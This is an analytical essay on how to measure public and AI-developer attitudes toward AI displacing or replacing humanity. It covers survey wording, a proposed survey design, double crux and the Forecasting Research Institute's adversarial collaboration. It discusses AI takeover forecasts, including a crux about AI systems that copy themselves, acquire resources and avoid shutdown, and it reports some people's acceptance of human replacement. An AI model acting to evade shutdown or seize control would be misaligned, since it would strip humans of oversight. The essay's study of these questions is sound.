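Roser compared five American surveys and found that many people take a middle answer when they can. When the Pew Research Center asked in its 2026 survey whether people were more concerned or more excited about AI, 52 per cent were more concerned, 9 per cent were more excited and 37 per cent chose the option in between. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, and reported 53 per cent for harm, 34 per cent for good and no middle answer. The negative share is almost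 the same in both surveys, but the positive share is nearly four times as large in Quinnipiac's. The questions differ in other ways too, so the middle option may not account for the whole gap.

Middle options are a particular problem in research on successionism because Karl's honest answer is in the middle. He would have to invent a preference if there were no middle option, but choosing one would group him with people who have no opinion or did not read the question properly. The best solution is probably to label the midpoint "equally good" and offer "I don't know" separately.

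The choice of options affects support for policies as well. Blue Rose found that 58 per cent of people would push a button to stop AI from advancing. Quinnipiac gave respondents four options, and only 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until somebody could evaluate its safety, while 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Many people who would push the button might prefer a slowdown if offered one, so the two polls don't show that the public changed its mind between September and November.

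Pollsters can also raise or lower support by including a reason in the question. Sharyl Attkisson's *(POLL) 41% of young voters say they’d give AI government power* (2025) describes a survey of 1,496 likely American voters aged 18 to 39. Thirty-five per cent supported letting an AI system control all of the world's largest militaries, "with the goal of reducing war casualties", and 56 per cent opposed it. Respondents may assume that the AI would achieve the stated goal, so some could support the idea only because they forecast that it would save lives. To measure the effect of the phrase, the pollsters would have had to leave it out for half of the sample.

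*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* cites a poll whose phrasing favours human control. In it, 77 per cent said that AI must stay under human control, with people able to stop it when needed, and 11 per cent preferred to give AI more independence "for speed and scale". Speed and scale are odd reasons for wanting to hand over the future, and neither option fit someone who thought that AI would govern more wisely than we do or that machines deserved their turn.

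Still, the public's dislike of AI control shows up in surveys with very different questions. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten respondents would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on matters such as hiring, loans and parole, although 72 per cent had used a major AI tool. Some of this reluctance probably comes from a forecast that the AI would make mistakes. Pollsters would need to ask about an AI that never made any to find out how much.

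Wording has had its most extreme effect on forecasts. In the study by Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, described earlier, the public's median estimate of existential risk from AI fell from 5 per cent to about 1 in 15 million when the format changed. But if everyone in a survey answers in the same format, their answers may still show who thinks displacement is more likely than others do.

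### Why a small minority is hard to count

Roser included only surveys that recruited people at random, not those that used opt-in online panels, which anybody can join. He cites an opt-in poll in which 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3 per cent agreed.

Blue Rose Research (2026) says it ran its December 2025 surveys "via online web panels". If anyone can sign up for those panels, and the firm also used them for its November poll, that poll would be the kind that Roser leaves out. This is not a strong reason to doubt that most Americans dislike the idea of an AI-run future, because careless answers are unlikely to produce a 67 per cent majority, and the better surveys also find more negative views than positive ones.

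Random answers would be a serious problem for anyone counting successionists, though. Suppose 2 per cent of people would welcome AI replacing humanity, and a tenth of respondents click "yes" or "no" at random. The random clickers contribute 5 percentage points of "yes" answers and everyone else contributes 1.8, so 6.8 per cent of respondents appear to welcome replacement, but most of them don't hold that view. Researchers can reduce the problem by recruiting respondents at random, checking that they are paying attention and asking the question again with the wording reversed.

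### Guesses about AI developers

A national sample of 2,000 contains few AI developers, if any, yet their views could have much more influence than most people's on whether displacement happens. The available figures for developers come from people's impressions. For example, Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover. Williams reports that Teslo thinks the view is even more common inside the AI companies, and he has called it mainstream among effective altruists.

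Teslo's estimate of 30 to 40 per cent is more precise than conversations can support. She had been living in San Francisco for three weeks when she published it. People who hold striking views about the future of humanity are more likely to bring them up, and a newcomer interested in those views will hear more of them. The AI safety community also has no list of members, so it's unclear what the figure is a percentage of. Even with such a list, a pollster would have to question about 350 randomly chosen people to estimate the share to within 5 percentage points.

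Support and resignation are also hard to tell apart in conversation. Teslo describes an interview with Tao Lin, a researcher on Anthropic's safeguards team, who calmly explained that AI would make nearly everyone permanently unemployable. He agreed that people should be angry with him and everyone else developing it. An observer might count him as a supporter of that future because he is helping to build it, or as an opponent because he thinks the anger is justified. Mowshowitz believes most AI companies and their leaders know handover is not a good solution but don't have a better one. If he is right, many of the people Teslo counts as supporters may only be resigned to handover.

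The other estimate is of how many AI developers would accept human extinction. Critch (2024), in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, thinks that more than 1 per cent of them, and maybe as many as 10 per cent, seem to feel okay with causing it in the service of other goals. He bases this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues in the field, many of whom told him that humanity "probably doesn't deserve to survive" and that AI should replace it.

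Hundreds of conversations are better evidence than three weeks of them, and Critch is right to give only a rough number. But he did not choose these colleagues at random or, as far as he says, ask them all the same question. Some may have been provoking him, and others may have hidden a view they knew he would hate. The reason Critch's colleagues gave also differs from Karl's. Karl does not think humanity deserves to die out, and someone who does might be just as satisfied with an empty Earth as with one run by AI.

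Critch's definition of successionism combines a forecast with a value judgement. His successionists foresee that AI will lead to human extinction within our lifetimes, and accept it. By that definition, a philosopher who would welcome replacement but thinks it will take a thousand years is not a successionist. If she later shortened her forecast to thirty years, she would become one without changing her values.

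Critch's forecast also depends on other people's values. He puts the probability of extinction at about 85 per cent, with 35 points from humanity losing control of one of the first very capable AI systems and 50 from people gradually ceding the Earth to machines afterwards. He expects the second process to happen because he thinks between 1 and 10 per cent of humanity will be willing to tolerate it, and will grow more powerful as it goes on. (This prediction is about people in general and is separate from his estimate for AI developers today.) One reader of the essay replied that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose extinction, so it would be harder to convince them that it was coming. A reliable count of how many influential people would accept extinction could settle part of this disagreement.

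Teslo's and Critch's estimates could both be right, because they concern different views held by different groups. Nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of AI developers whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity. AI Impacts asked researchers for forecasts, and the survey that Sandle reported was about slowing AI down, so neither covers this question.

### A survey that would separate the answers

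A survey that filled it would begin with a forecast in terms that don't imply a judgement. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recalls how headlines turned AI Impacts' results into a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity, although the question behind the most quoted figure was about "extremely bad" outcomes. The new question could be:

> How likely is each of these situations at the end of 2100? Your answers should add up to 100 per cent. Ignore whether people agreed to the situation.
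>
> A. Humans make the main decisions about the world's future, or could take back the power to make them.
>
> B. Humans are alive, but AI systems make those decisions and humans cannot take back the power.
>
> C. No humans are alive, and AI systems run the Earth.
>
> D. No humans are alive, and no AI systems run the Earth.

The probability of displacement is B plus C, and the probability of extinction is C plus D. Without the instruction about agreement, some respondents might leave out a handover that people had chosen. Half the sample would answer in percentages, and the other half in odds after seeing examples of rare events, so the researchers could check whether their conclusions depended on the format.

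The next part would measure valuations with conditional questions like those described earlier. The researchers could randomly vary four features: whether humans are alive, whether they consented, whether the AIs are conscious and whether the AIs preserve human culture. Two versions of each feature give 16 scenarios. Each respondent would rate one scenario that everyone sees, then three chosen at random. The shared scenario allows a comparison between people, and the random ones show which features affect their answers. People are also less likely to adjust their scores to look consistent when they give only four ratings.

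Respondents should also rate the AI-run future they consider most likely. Karl might give the standard scenario, with its happy and conscious AIs, the same score as a human future. If he gave a much lower score to the future he expects, he would still have a reason to support a slowdown. If he gave it the same score, the researchers would know that his calm depends partly on optimism about what companies will build.

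All these ratings need a scale that means the same thing to everyone. A lifeless Earth would be a poor choice for the bottom, because Ines would not consider it bad if nobody suffered. Something that nearly everyone dislikes for similar reasons would work better. Zero could mean "as good as a future that humans run", and −10 could mean "as much worse as if a pandemic killed a tenth of the people alive today and the world then recovered". People could go below −10, so the scale would no longer be too short for Ruth. Even this anchor is imperfect, because respondents will differ in how bad they think the pandemic would be.

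Half of the sample would give valuations before forecasts, and the other half would forecast first. If people who had just described displacement as terrible gave it a higher probability than people who had not yet been asked to judge it, that would reveal a severity effect. A lower probability would suggest desirability bias.

The policy question would come last and describe one specific measure, for example a ten-year international ban on training more capable AI systems. The question should stipulate that the ban would work. Otherwise Ruth and Karl might disagree because one of them doubted that governments could enforce the ban. The question should also say that the ban would delay some new medicines by several years. Respondents would rate their support from 0 to 10, so those who wanted something milder could say so.

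### Dividing up the disagreement

The researchers could then use a regression, a statistical method for estimating how an outcome varies with several other measurements:

support = a + b × forecast + c × badness + d × (forecast × badness)

Here *badness* is the valuation with its sign reversed, so a score of −8 becomes 8. The regression finds the values of a, b, c and d that best predict people's support for the ban. The last term is necessary because a forecast should matter more to people who think displacement would be worse. If everyone reasoned by expected loss, d would be positive and b and c would be close to zero. Coleman and colleagues' experiments suggest that people do not reason so neatly, so the other terms should stay.

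The researchers would compare regressions with different terms to see how much of the disagreement each part explains. In an invented example, forecasts alone explain 20 per cent of the variation in support, badness alone explains 10 per cent, and the two together explain 26 per cent. Forecasts then add 20 points if entered first and 16 if entered second, while badness adds 10 or 6. A common solution is to average the two orders, which gives 18 points to forecasts and 8 to badness. If adding a term for their combination raised the total to 30 per cent, the extra 4 points would belong to the combination. The remaining 70 per cent would come from everything else, including trust in governments, attitudes to medical delays and careless answers.

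Careless or unstable answers would also distort the division. If people's forecasts changed from week to week while their valuations stayed the same, the regression would probably understate how much forecasts matter. The researchers could ask some respondents the same questions two weeks later, measure how consistent their answers were and correct for the inconsistency.

The researchers would also have to avoid concluding that values are unimportant just because most people share them. Suppose 60 per cent of people who dislike displacement support the ban, and none of those who accept it do. If 3 per cent of the sample accept displacement, whether a person accepts it explains only about 4 per cent of the variation in support for the ban. If 30 per cent accept it, that figure rises to about 31 per cent, even though accepting displacement has the same effect on a person's answer in both cases.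 The researchers should therefore analyse the public and AI developers separately, since Blue Rose's results suggest that most of the public dislikes an AI-run future, while opinion among developers may be more divided.

Reaching the developers would be difficult. AI Impacts contacted authors of conference papers, but that method misses engineers who don't publish. Ideally, an independent pollster would draw a random sample from the main AI companies' staff lists, but the companies would have to agree. People with strong feelings about AI risk might be more likely to reply than people as relaxed as Karl, and some who did reply might hide an unpopular view. But the sample would not have to be enormous. If 5 per cent of developers would accept extinction and admitted it, a random sample of 1,000 would usually put the figure between 3.6 and 6.4 per cent, precise enough to rule out both ends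 of Critch's range.

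## Double crux and structured collaboration between people who disagree

A survey can show that two people give different answers without showing why, and sometimes the quickest way to find out is for them to talk. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) developed double crux, a procedure for such conversations, for its workshops on reasoning, and Sabien (2017) explained it to the public in *Double crux*.

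A crux is a claim that would change your position in a dispute if you changed your mind about it. A double crux is a crux that both people share, where one believes the claim and the other doesn't. Sabien's example is a disagreement about whether pupils should wear uniforms. One person supports uniforms because they believe uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge each other by their clothes, and the other thinks this is wishful thinking. If either changed their mind about that effect, they would also change their mind about uniforms, so they can investigate whether the effect is real instead of continuing to argue about uniforms.

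The procedure has five steps:

1. **Find a disagreement.** A difference in confidence will do, such as 60 per cent against 90.
2. **Make it specific.** Define the terms, pick a test case and, where possible, discuss what to do rather than what is better.
3. **Look for double cruxes.** Each person lists their own cruxes before hearing the other's, and then they compare lists.
4. **Check them.** Each person imagines learning that they were wrong about the crux, and considers whether they really would change their mind.
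5. **Repeat.** The crux becomes the new disagreement, and the search continues until they reach something that research or an experiment could settle.

### A conversation about slowing AI

Ruth and Karl could not use double crux on the law to slow AI down, because they both oppose it. But either of them could use the method with the campaigner, Maya. She and Ruth would soon find a double crux. Maya thinks AI will displace humans unless governments slow it down, Ruth thinks it will remain a tool, and each would change her position on the law if she changed her mind about whether AI will displace humans. They can then look at the evidence together.

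Maya starts the same way with Karl. "If you were sure AI would displace us, would you support slowing down?" she asks. "No," says Karl. "I'm fairly sure already." The forecast is not a crux for him, and it couldn't have been a double crux because he and Maya both think displacement is likely.

Maya doesn't yet know that she and Karl have different values. Karl might oppose the law because he thinks it would fail, or because it would delay new medicines. So she asks him to suppose that the law would certainly prevent displacement and delay nothing else. "I still wouldn't bother," he says. "What would we be preventing?" She says that people would lose control of their own future, and he replies that he doesn't see why it has to be people who control it.

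They write down the claim that a world run by wise, happy machines would be about as good as a world run by people. Karl believes it and Maya doesn't. Maya admits that she would stop campaigning if she came to believe it, and Karl says he would vote for the law if he stopped believing it, so this value judgement is their double crux.

Maya repeats the procedure by asking what would change Karl's mind about the claim. "If they only acted happy and didn't feel anything," he says, "it would be a waste of a planet." Whether the machines are conscious is a crux for him but not for Maya, who would object to them taking over either way.

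| Claim | Maya's view | Karl's view | Would Maya switch sides if she changed her mind? | Would Karl? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will displace humans unless governments slow it down | True | True | Yes | No |
| The law would prevent displacement | True | Doubtful | Yes | No |
| The successors would be conscious | Doubtful | True | No | Yes |
| A world run by wise, happy machines would be as good as one run by people | False | True | Yes | Yes |

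Only the bottom row is a double crux. If Maya had stopped after Karl's first "No", she would have known that more evidence about timelines was useless, but not what to talk about instead.

### When the crux is a value

Sabien designed the procedure mainly for factual disagreements. The essay advises people to discuss what they could observe rather than "what's good or bad", which would steer Maya and Karl away from the claim that divides them. Sabien's *Double Crux*, a version of the essay in CFAR's handbook, reasons that if two people who disagree are both moral, intelligent and capable of mature reasoning, they must have different underlying beliefs. But Maya and Karl could both fit that description, agree on every fact about AI and still want different futures. Elsewhere, the handbook acknowledges that people's opinions can depend on principles about what is right or good as well as what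 is true.

Sabien also asks participants to be confident that almost every well-defined question has a clear-cut answer, even if nobody could ever find it. One example is whether orange is superior to green. Maya and Karl can keep looking for a fact about which world is better if they think there is one, but they may have nothing left to look for if they think values are more like tastes.

They can still use what they have found. Evidence about machine consciousness could change Karl's vote, so Maya should spend her time on that. Karl can test Maya's position by asking, for example, whether she would accept successors who descended from people by gradual enhancement. If she would, her objection isn't simply that the successors aren't human. They can also look for a policy that suits them both. Karl won't slow AI down to keep people in charge, but he might support a ban on building successors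 until somebody can tell whether they would be conscious, and Maya would welcome the delay.

If none of this brings them closer, Maya and Karl have still met the handbook's standard for success, which is that both accept the same if-then statements. They agree that the law is worth having if rule by wise, happy machines would be a serious loss, and not otherwise. They understand each other better, but they can't use double crux to decide who is right.

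Labelling each crux by type as the conversation goes on would help. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about arguments over AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts the premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. The paper starts from the observation that both sides want AI to benefit humanity. That may well be true of the podcast's guests, but it isn't a safe assumption about Karl.

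### Does double crux work?

The handbook reports "some preliminary success" with double crux but says the technique "has yet to receive formal study". The evidence for it is therefore the experience of the people who teach it, who probably judge it less critically than others would.

One reader of *Double crux* suggested that the crux itself might not matter much, and that the method may work mainly by giving people something to do other than try to win. A trial could test this by randomly assigning some pairs to double crux and others to an equally long, friendly discussion without it. Afterwards, the researchers could tell each pair how their supposed crux had turned out and see whether anyone changed sides.

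A reader of the handbook described another problem. Several people who practised double crux were arguing about something like whether a surgeon was operating correctly, though none of them knew any surgery. They searched their own beliefs for a crux when they should have consulted a textbook. Maya and Karl could easily make the same mistake about machine consciousness.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

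In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more elaborate version of this, an adversarial collaboration in which people who disagree work together to identify the evidence that would shift each side's views. The project brought together 22 people with very different forecasts of whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024).

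Eleven participants were "concerned", and the researchers found them largely through staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder, and the effective altruism movement. The other eleven were "skeptics", including nine superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. The project defined an existential catastrophe as either human extinction or a collapse that began before 2100 and lasted at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. Participants could forecast this without judging whether it would be bad, but the definition leaves out human disempowerment.

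Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued on a private forum and met one-to-one by video every two weeks. In those calls, each person summarised the other's position before the pair looked for cruxes. Participants and researchers proposed about 250 cruxes, and the participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and slower ones on four.

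The concerned group's median probability of catastrophe fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Argument may not have caused even these changes. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another had shifted some probability from existential catastrophe to AI "takeover", which falls outside the definition of existential catastrophe, so we can't tell from the lower forecast whether that participant had become more optimistic about the future.

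The two sides seem to have understood each other. In a survey at the end, each group's summary of the other's best arguments mostly matched what the other group had written, so Field's suggestion that many sceptics don't know the arguments doesn't explain much of this disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues think some of it comes from deeper habits of thought. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments, while the concerned group began from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out others. These are differences about what counts as good evidence, and they could lead two people with identical values to make different forecasts.

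Adversarial collaborations rarely end with one side adopting the other's view. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) reports responses from 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 of them. About 34 per cent said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24 per cent said nobody had, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. All had completed their projects, so the results exclude collaborations that were abandoned. Scholars can also often settle a point by running an experiment, but nobody can run one to settle a forecast about the year 2100.

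### Measuring how much a crux matters

Double crux sorts claims into those that would change your mind and those that wouldn't. Forecasts can change by small amounts, so Rosenberg and colleagues measured cruxes by degree. Their measure, "value of information", is how much a person expects to learn about the main question from finding out how the crux turns out.

Their example is a concerned participant who gives catastrophe a 25 per cent chance. She thinks a certain event has a 20 per cent chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, her forecast will fall to 6.2 per cent, and if it doesn't, her forecast will rise to 29.7 per cent. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is the forecast she started with:

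0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

If the average came out lower, she would already have a reason to lower her forecast. So she can't expect the crux to move her in one direction, but she can expect it to leave her less uncertain. The calculation is equivalent to using a standard measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no question, where p is the probability of "yes":

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

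This measure is 1 when p is 50 per cent and 0 when the person is certain either way. For the participant's 25 per cent, it is 0.811. It will be 0.335 if the crux event happens and 0.878 if it doesn't, so its expected value is 0.2 × 0.335 + 0.8 × 0.878 = 0.769. On average, resolving the crux would therefore remove 0.042 of her original 0.811, or about 5 per cent. Learning whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all of it.

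A typical concerned participant's best crux scored about this well. The median score for each person's best crux was 5.3 per cent in the concerned group and 9.5 per cent among the sceptics. But cruxes that were informative for one group were often uninformative for the other. The concerned group's top-ranked crux for 2030 was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. If that happened, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6 per cent, and the median sceptic's would not change.

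Rosenberg and colleagues therefore used a separate measure, the "value of discrimination", for how much a crux would narrow the gap between two people. The best shared crux was whether evaluators would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the wild. The table shows how this crux would affect the pair with the median result, a sceptic and a concerned participant given the aliases Blake and Yael.

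| | Blake's forecast of catastrophe | Yael's forecast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer is known | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake thought there was a 15 per cent chance that evaluators would find these abilities, and Yael thought 31.5 per cent. The researchers combined these into 22 per cent. Weighting the last two gaps by that probability gives an average of about 21.7 points, and the researchers' own measure, which uses logarithms, gives 21.5. Either way, resolving the crux should close only about 5 per cent of the gap between them. It should narrow the gap because Yael would become less worried if evaluators found nothing alarming. Alarming evidence would widen it, since Yael would react much more strongly than Blake.

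A single question can sometimes resolve most of a large disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that there is probably no such question when people disagree a lot, because otherwise they would already disagree less, but this is too pessimistic as a general rule. Its full report imagines a counterexample in which Alice gives extinction a 1 per cent chance and Bob gives it 40 per cent. They agree that explosive economic growth by 2030 would make extinction very likely, but Alice thinks such growth has a 1 per cent chance and Bob thinks it has a 44 per cent chance. Waiting until 2030 would resolve almost all of their disagreement. The real participants had no crux like that, partly because they disagreed about what events would mean. Ten thought explosive growth by 2070 would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four thought it would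 make no difference.

All these figures depend on people knowing what would change their minds, and participants were not very good at this. One question described two hypothetical incidents in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. After about ten minutes' thought, concerned participants gave a median estimate of 37 per cent for the risk of catastrophe if this happened. When the group spent about an hour on a version of the question, the median was 17 per cent, lower than their forecast without any such incidents. Concerned participants also often said that particular policies would barely affect their forecasts, but several then lowered their forecasts because of news about policy. Double crux has the same weakness because it relies on people's predictions about themselves, such as Karl's claim that he would vote for the law if the machines felt nothing.

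### The year AI displaces humans

At a participant's suggestion, the researchers added a survey about the longer term, and the answers to one of its questions are very close to forecasts of AI displacement. Participants gave the year, if any, by which they expected to agree that AI had displaced humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future" and had at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023.

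| Forecast | Concerned group's median | Sceptics' median |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms humans at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Such AI exists by 2100 but is not in wide use | 4% | 20.4% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life very bad, before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
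| The same harms within about 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year by which AI has displaced humans | 2045 | 2450 |

The groups nearly agreed about when AI would outperform people at most cognitive work, but their dates for displacement were 405 years apart. Three of the eleven sceptics answered "Never". Sceptics argued that some important tasks would still need humans, that machines would be slow to learn physical skills, and that societies might choose not to use powerful AI widely. These answers are from 2023, and the participants' views may well have changed.

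Rosenberg and colleagues note that not all participants would see displacement as bad, and some told the researchers so. One unnamed sceptic wrote that a vastly superintelligent AI would take power "of course", and that in most situations they would be upset if it did not. Participants in structured studies rarely volunteer that they would welcome displacement. This sceptic was in the group with low risk estimates, so anyone who looked only at p(doom) would have put them in the same category as Ruth.

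The sceptic isn't necessarily a successionist, though. In the same comment, they predict that the AI will have at least somewhat pro-human values, because developers will train it on human data and with pro-human goals. The sceptic may want AI to look after people, which is closer to supporting a handover than to successionism. To find out, somebody would have had to ask how they would feel about an equally wise AI in a world without humans.

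A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that the displacement question was unclear about whether displacement includes humans deferring to AI advisers who truly represent their interests, people slowly enhancing themselves until they become artificial intelligences, or people carefully choosing AI successors to control their resources. The comparison with other species rules out some weak forms of deference, since other animals can't dismiss the humans who control them. But it doesn't settle whether enhanced people count as humans or as AI. Two participants who expected the same future could therefore have given dates centuries apart. The institute lists its definition of "AI takeover" as something to improve, because it may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad.

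If the definition were changed to match those intuitions, so that "takeover" meant only the bad futures, the sceptic who would welcome AI rule might answer "Never" despite being sure that AI rule was coming. A question about who holds power and whether humans are alive, like the one proposed earlier, would avoid this problem. The main report describes no question asking participants how good or bad displacement would be. Participants were asked to forecast how people would rate their own lives, but someone can expect people to be content under AI and still think the loss of control terrible.

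This omission matters even for the concerned group. A member who gave the median answer to every question would think AI will probably have displaced humans by 2045, but would put the chance of extinction, a halved population or very bad lives by 2100 at 35 per cent. She must therefore see at least a 15 per cent chance (50 minus 35) that AI displaces humans and none of those harms happens by 2100. We can't tell from the study whether she would call that future a disaster or a success.

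It also doesn't show how much the two groups disagree about what to do. One sceptic thought policymakers should respond to a 1 per cent chance of AI killing 60 per cent of humanity in the same way as to a 25 per cent chance. This sceptic could support the same laws as Yael despite their very different forecasts.

Researchers could use similar arithmetic to measure cruxes for valuations. In the invented scores given earlier, Karl rated a world of conscious AIs 0 and a world of AIs that feel nothing −9. Suppose he thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the successors would be conscious. His average score is −1.8, and learning the answer would either raise it by 1.8 or lower it by 7.2, so the expected size of the change is about 2.9 points. Ruth gave both worlds −8, so the answer would not change her score. If people who would accept AI successors worked with people who would not, they could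 look for facts that changed both sides' scores. If they found none after eight weeks, that would be fairly good evidence that the two sides differ in values.

### Views before and after a talk at Harvard

In March 2026 the physicist Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, measured how an evening event affected the audience's views. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the case that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees completed matching surveys before and after the event.

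Their mean probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their answers, six lowered them and 54 did not change them. The biggest changes were among newcomers. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them. People's average confidence in their estimates also rose slightly, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale.

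These results fit the idea that arguments mostly move people who haven't heard them before, but the evidence is weak. The event had no comparison group, and people who had just listened to Soares may have felt they ought to sound more worried. The researchers did not follow up to see whether the changes lasted.

The survey did not measure how bad people thought extinction or disempowerment would be. The closest item was whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The share who strongly agreed rose from 73 to 85 per cent. Some of those who changed their answers may have come to think extinction more likely, and others may have come to think it worse, perhaps because Soares had made them picture it for the first time. Kestin and Soares could have distinguished these effects by also asking people, before and after the talk,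 to suppose that AI had replaced humanity and rate how good or bad that would be.

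## How respondents avoid the question

If Kestin and Soares had asked their audience to suppose that AI had replaced humanity, some people would probably have answered a different question. They might have explained why it will never happen or why nobody can prevent it, or described a future they prefer. Such answers can be honest attempts to improve a bad question, or ways to avoid saying something awkward. Either way, the interviewer still doesn't know whether the respondent thinks the outcome would be bad, but will often find out by asking one more question.

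| Answer | Follow-up |
|---|---|
| "It can't happen." | "Suppose it happened anyway, a thousand years from now. Would that be bad?" |
| "Nobody can stop it." | "Suppose a treaty would stop it and cost nothing. Would you want the treaty?" |
| "It beats extinction." | "Does it beat a future that humans run well?" |
| "We'll merge with the machines." | "Suppose merging turns out to be impossible. Should they still replace us?" |
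| "They'll be our children." | "Suppose they had learned nothing from us. Would you still be content?" |
| "They'll be better than we are." | "Suppose they are far cleverer than us but no kinder. What then?" |
| "It depends." | "On what? Describe the best and worst versions, and rate both." |

### Denying that it could happen

In November 2026 several technology executives argued in public about whether humans would keep control of society's future. According to EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society's Future* (2026), the computer scientist Yann LeCun responded by citing weaknesses in self-driving cars and robots, and said that AI still fails at many routine tasks children can manage. This was a fair reply, because part of the argument was about what AI will be able to do. But it would not have answered someone who asked him whether losing control would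 be bad.

Setting the outcome a thousand years in the future removes most disagreements about timing. An interviewer could go further and describe another planet where a species built machines that replaced it, so that respondents have no forecast about AI companies to defend. The drawback is that they also have no personal ties to that species. Panickssery, who compares attachment to humanity with loving her family, might calmly accept its replacement even though she would hate to see humans replaced.

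Some respondents silently disbelieve a stipulation and answer anyway, which is harder to notice than an open denial. Psychologists have found this in experiments on moral dilemmas. In a typical dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you push a large man into its path, and the experimenter states that his body will stop it. *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination* (Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies with 968 participants in total. Even when told outright what an action would lead to, participants substituted their own estimates of how likely that result was, and those estimates influenced their moral judgements.

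Someone who privately gives the push a 10 per cent chance of working is weighing one certain death against an average of half a life saved (0.1 × 5). She might refuse to push even if she would willingly kill one person to save five, so an experimenter would be wrong to treat her refusal as a moral objection. Ryazanov and colleagues warn that two scenarios may seem to differ morally only because people find one outcome more likely than the other.

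People can also disbelieve a stipulation that nobody gets hurt. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt used a story about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who have sex once, use contraception, tell nobody and come to no harm. Many people condemned them but struggled to say why, and Haidt took this as a sign that the judgement came from feeling rather than reasons. In *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) found that many people did not believe the story was harmless, so they had a reason for condemning the pair, but one that the experimenter had ruled out.

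None of these experiments was about AI. Doubts about probability may matter less for conditional questions, because respondents judge an outcome that is assumed to have happened, whereas in a trolley dilemma they decide whether to act, which depends partly on the chance of success. But doubts about harm and happiness apply directly. In the invented scores earlier, Karl rated a world of conscious AIs 0 and a world of AIs that feel nothing −9. If a researcher told him that the AIs were conscious and he privately thought this only 70 per cent likely, he might answer −2.7 (0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × −9). The researcher would then take him for somebody who mildly objects to AI rule.

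Implausibility may also shift everybody's answers in the same direction. Körner, Joffe and Deutsch (2019) found in *When Skeptical, Stick with the Norm* that people were more inclined to follow a moral rule, and less inclined to weigh consequences, when they found a dilemma implausible. If people treat "humans should be in charge" as a moral rule, some may fall back on it because they find a world of happy machines hard to believe in.

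Researchers can check whether respondents silently disbelieved a scenario's stipulations by asking them, after each rating, how likely they thought each one was. They should compare the believers with the doubters instead of dropping the doubters, because people who cannot imagine happy machines may also have different values from people who can.

### "We cannot stop it"

The lab employee in Teslo's essay called permanent disempowerment under a benevolent AI "not my preferred outcome", but said that superintelligence would lead to it and that "we cannot stop at this point".

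He told Teslo more than most people do. He made a forecast, said he would prefer something else, and ranked AI rule above extinction. But he did not say what he would prefer or how much he minds not getting it. Thinking that something is inevitable does not settle whether it is bad. Hardly anyone thinks it is pointless to ask whether a parent's death is sad just because all parents die.

Some of his colleagues might welcome the treaty in the follow-up question. Mowshowitz quotes a post in which Teslo describes telling a reporter that some people in San Francisco want an external force to stop them, but feel they can't stop on their own. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" replied that it is "easy to be against handoff in principle", but that organisations end up hastening the machine future, whatever their original goals. He may be right, but he answered a complaint about lost human agency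 with a forecast of who will succeed.

Someone can think that powerful AI is certain to arrive and that people can still decide who will be in charge afterwards. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes humanity as entering a rite of passage that is "both turbulent and inevitable", yet he calls the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling. Kulveit's suggestion that people come to approve of what they cannot prevent would apply to someone with this view only if they had also stopped believing that people can decide who will be in charge.

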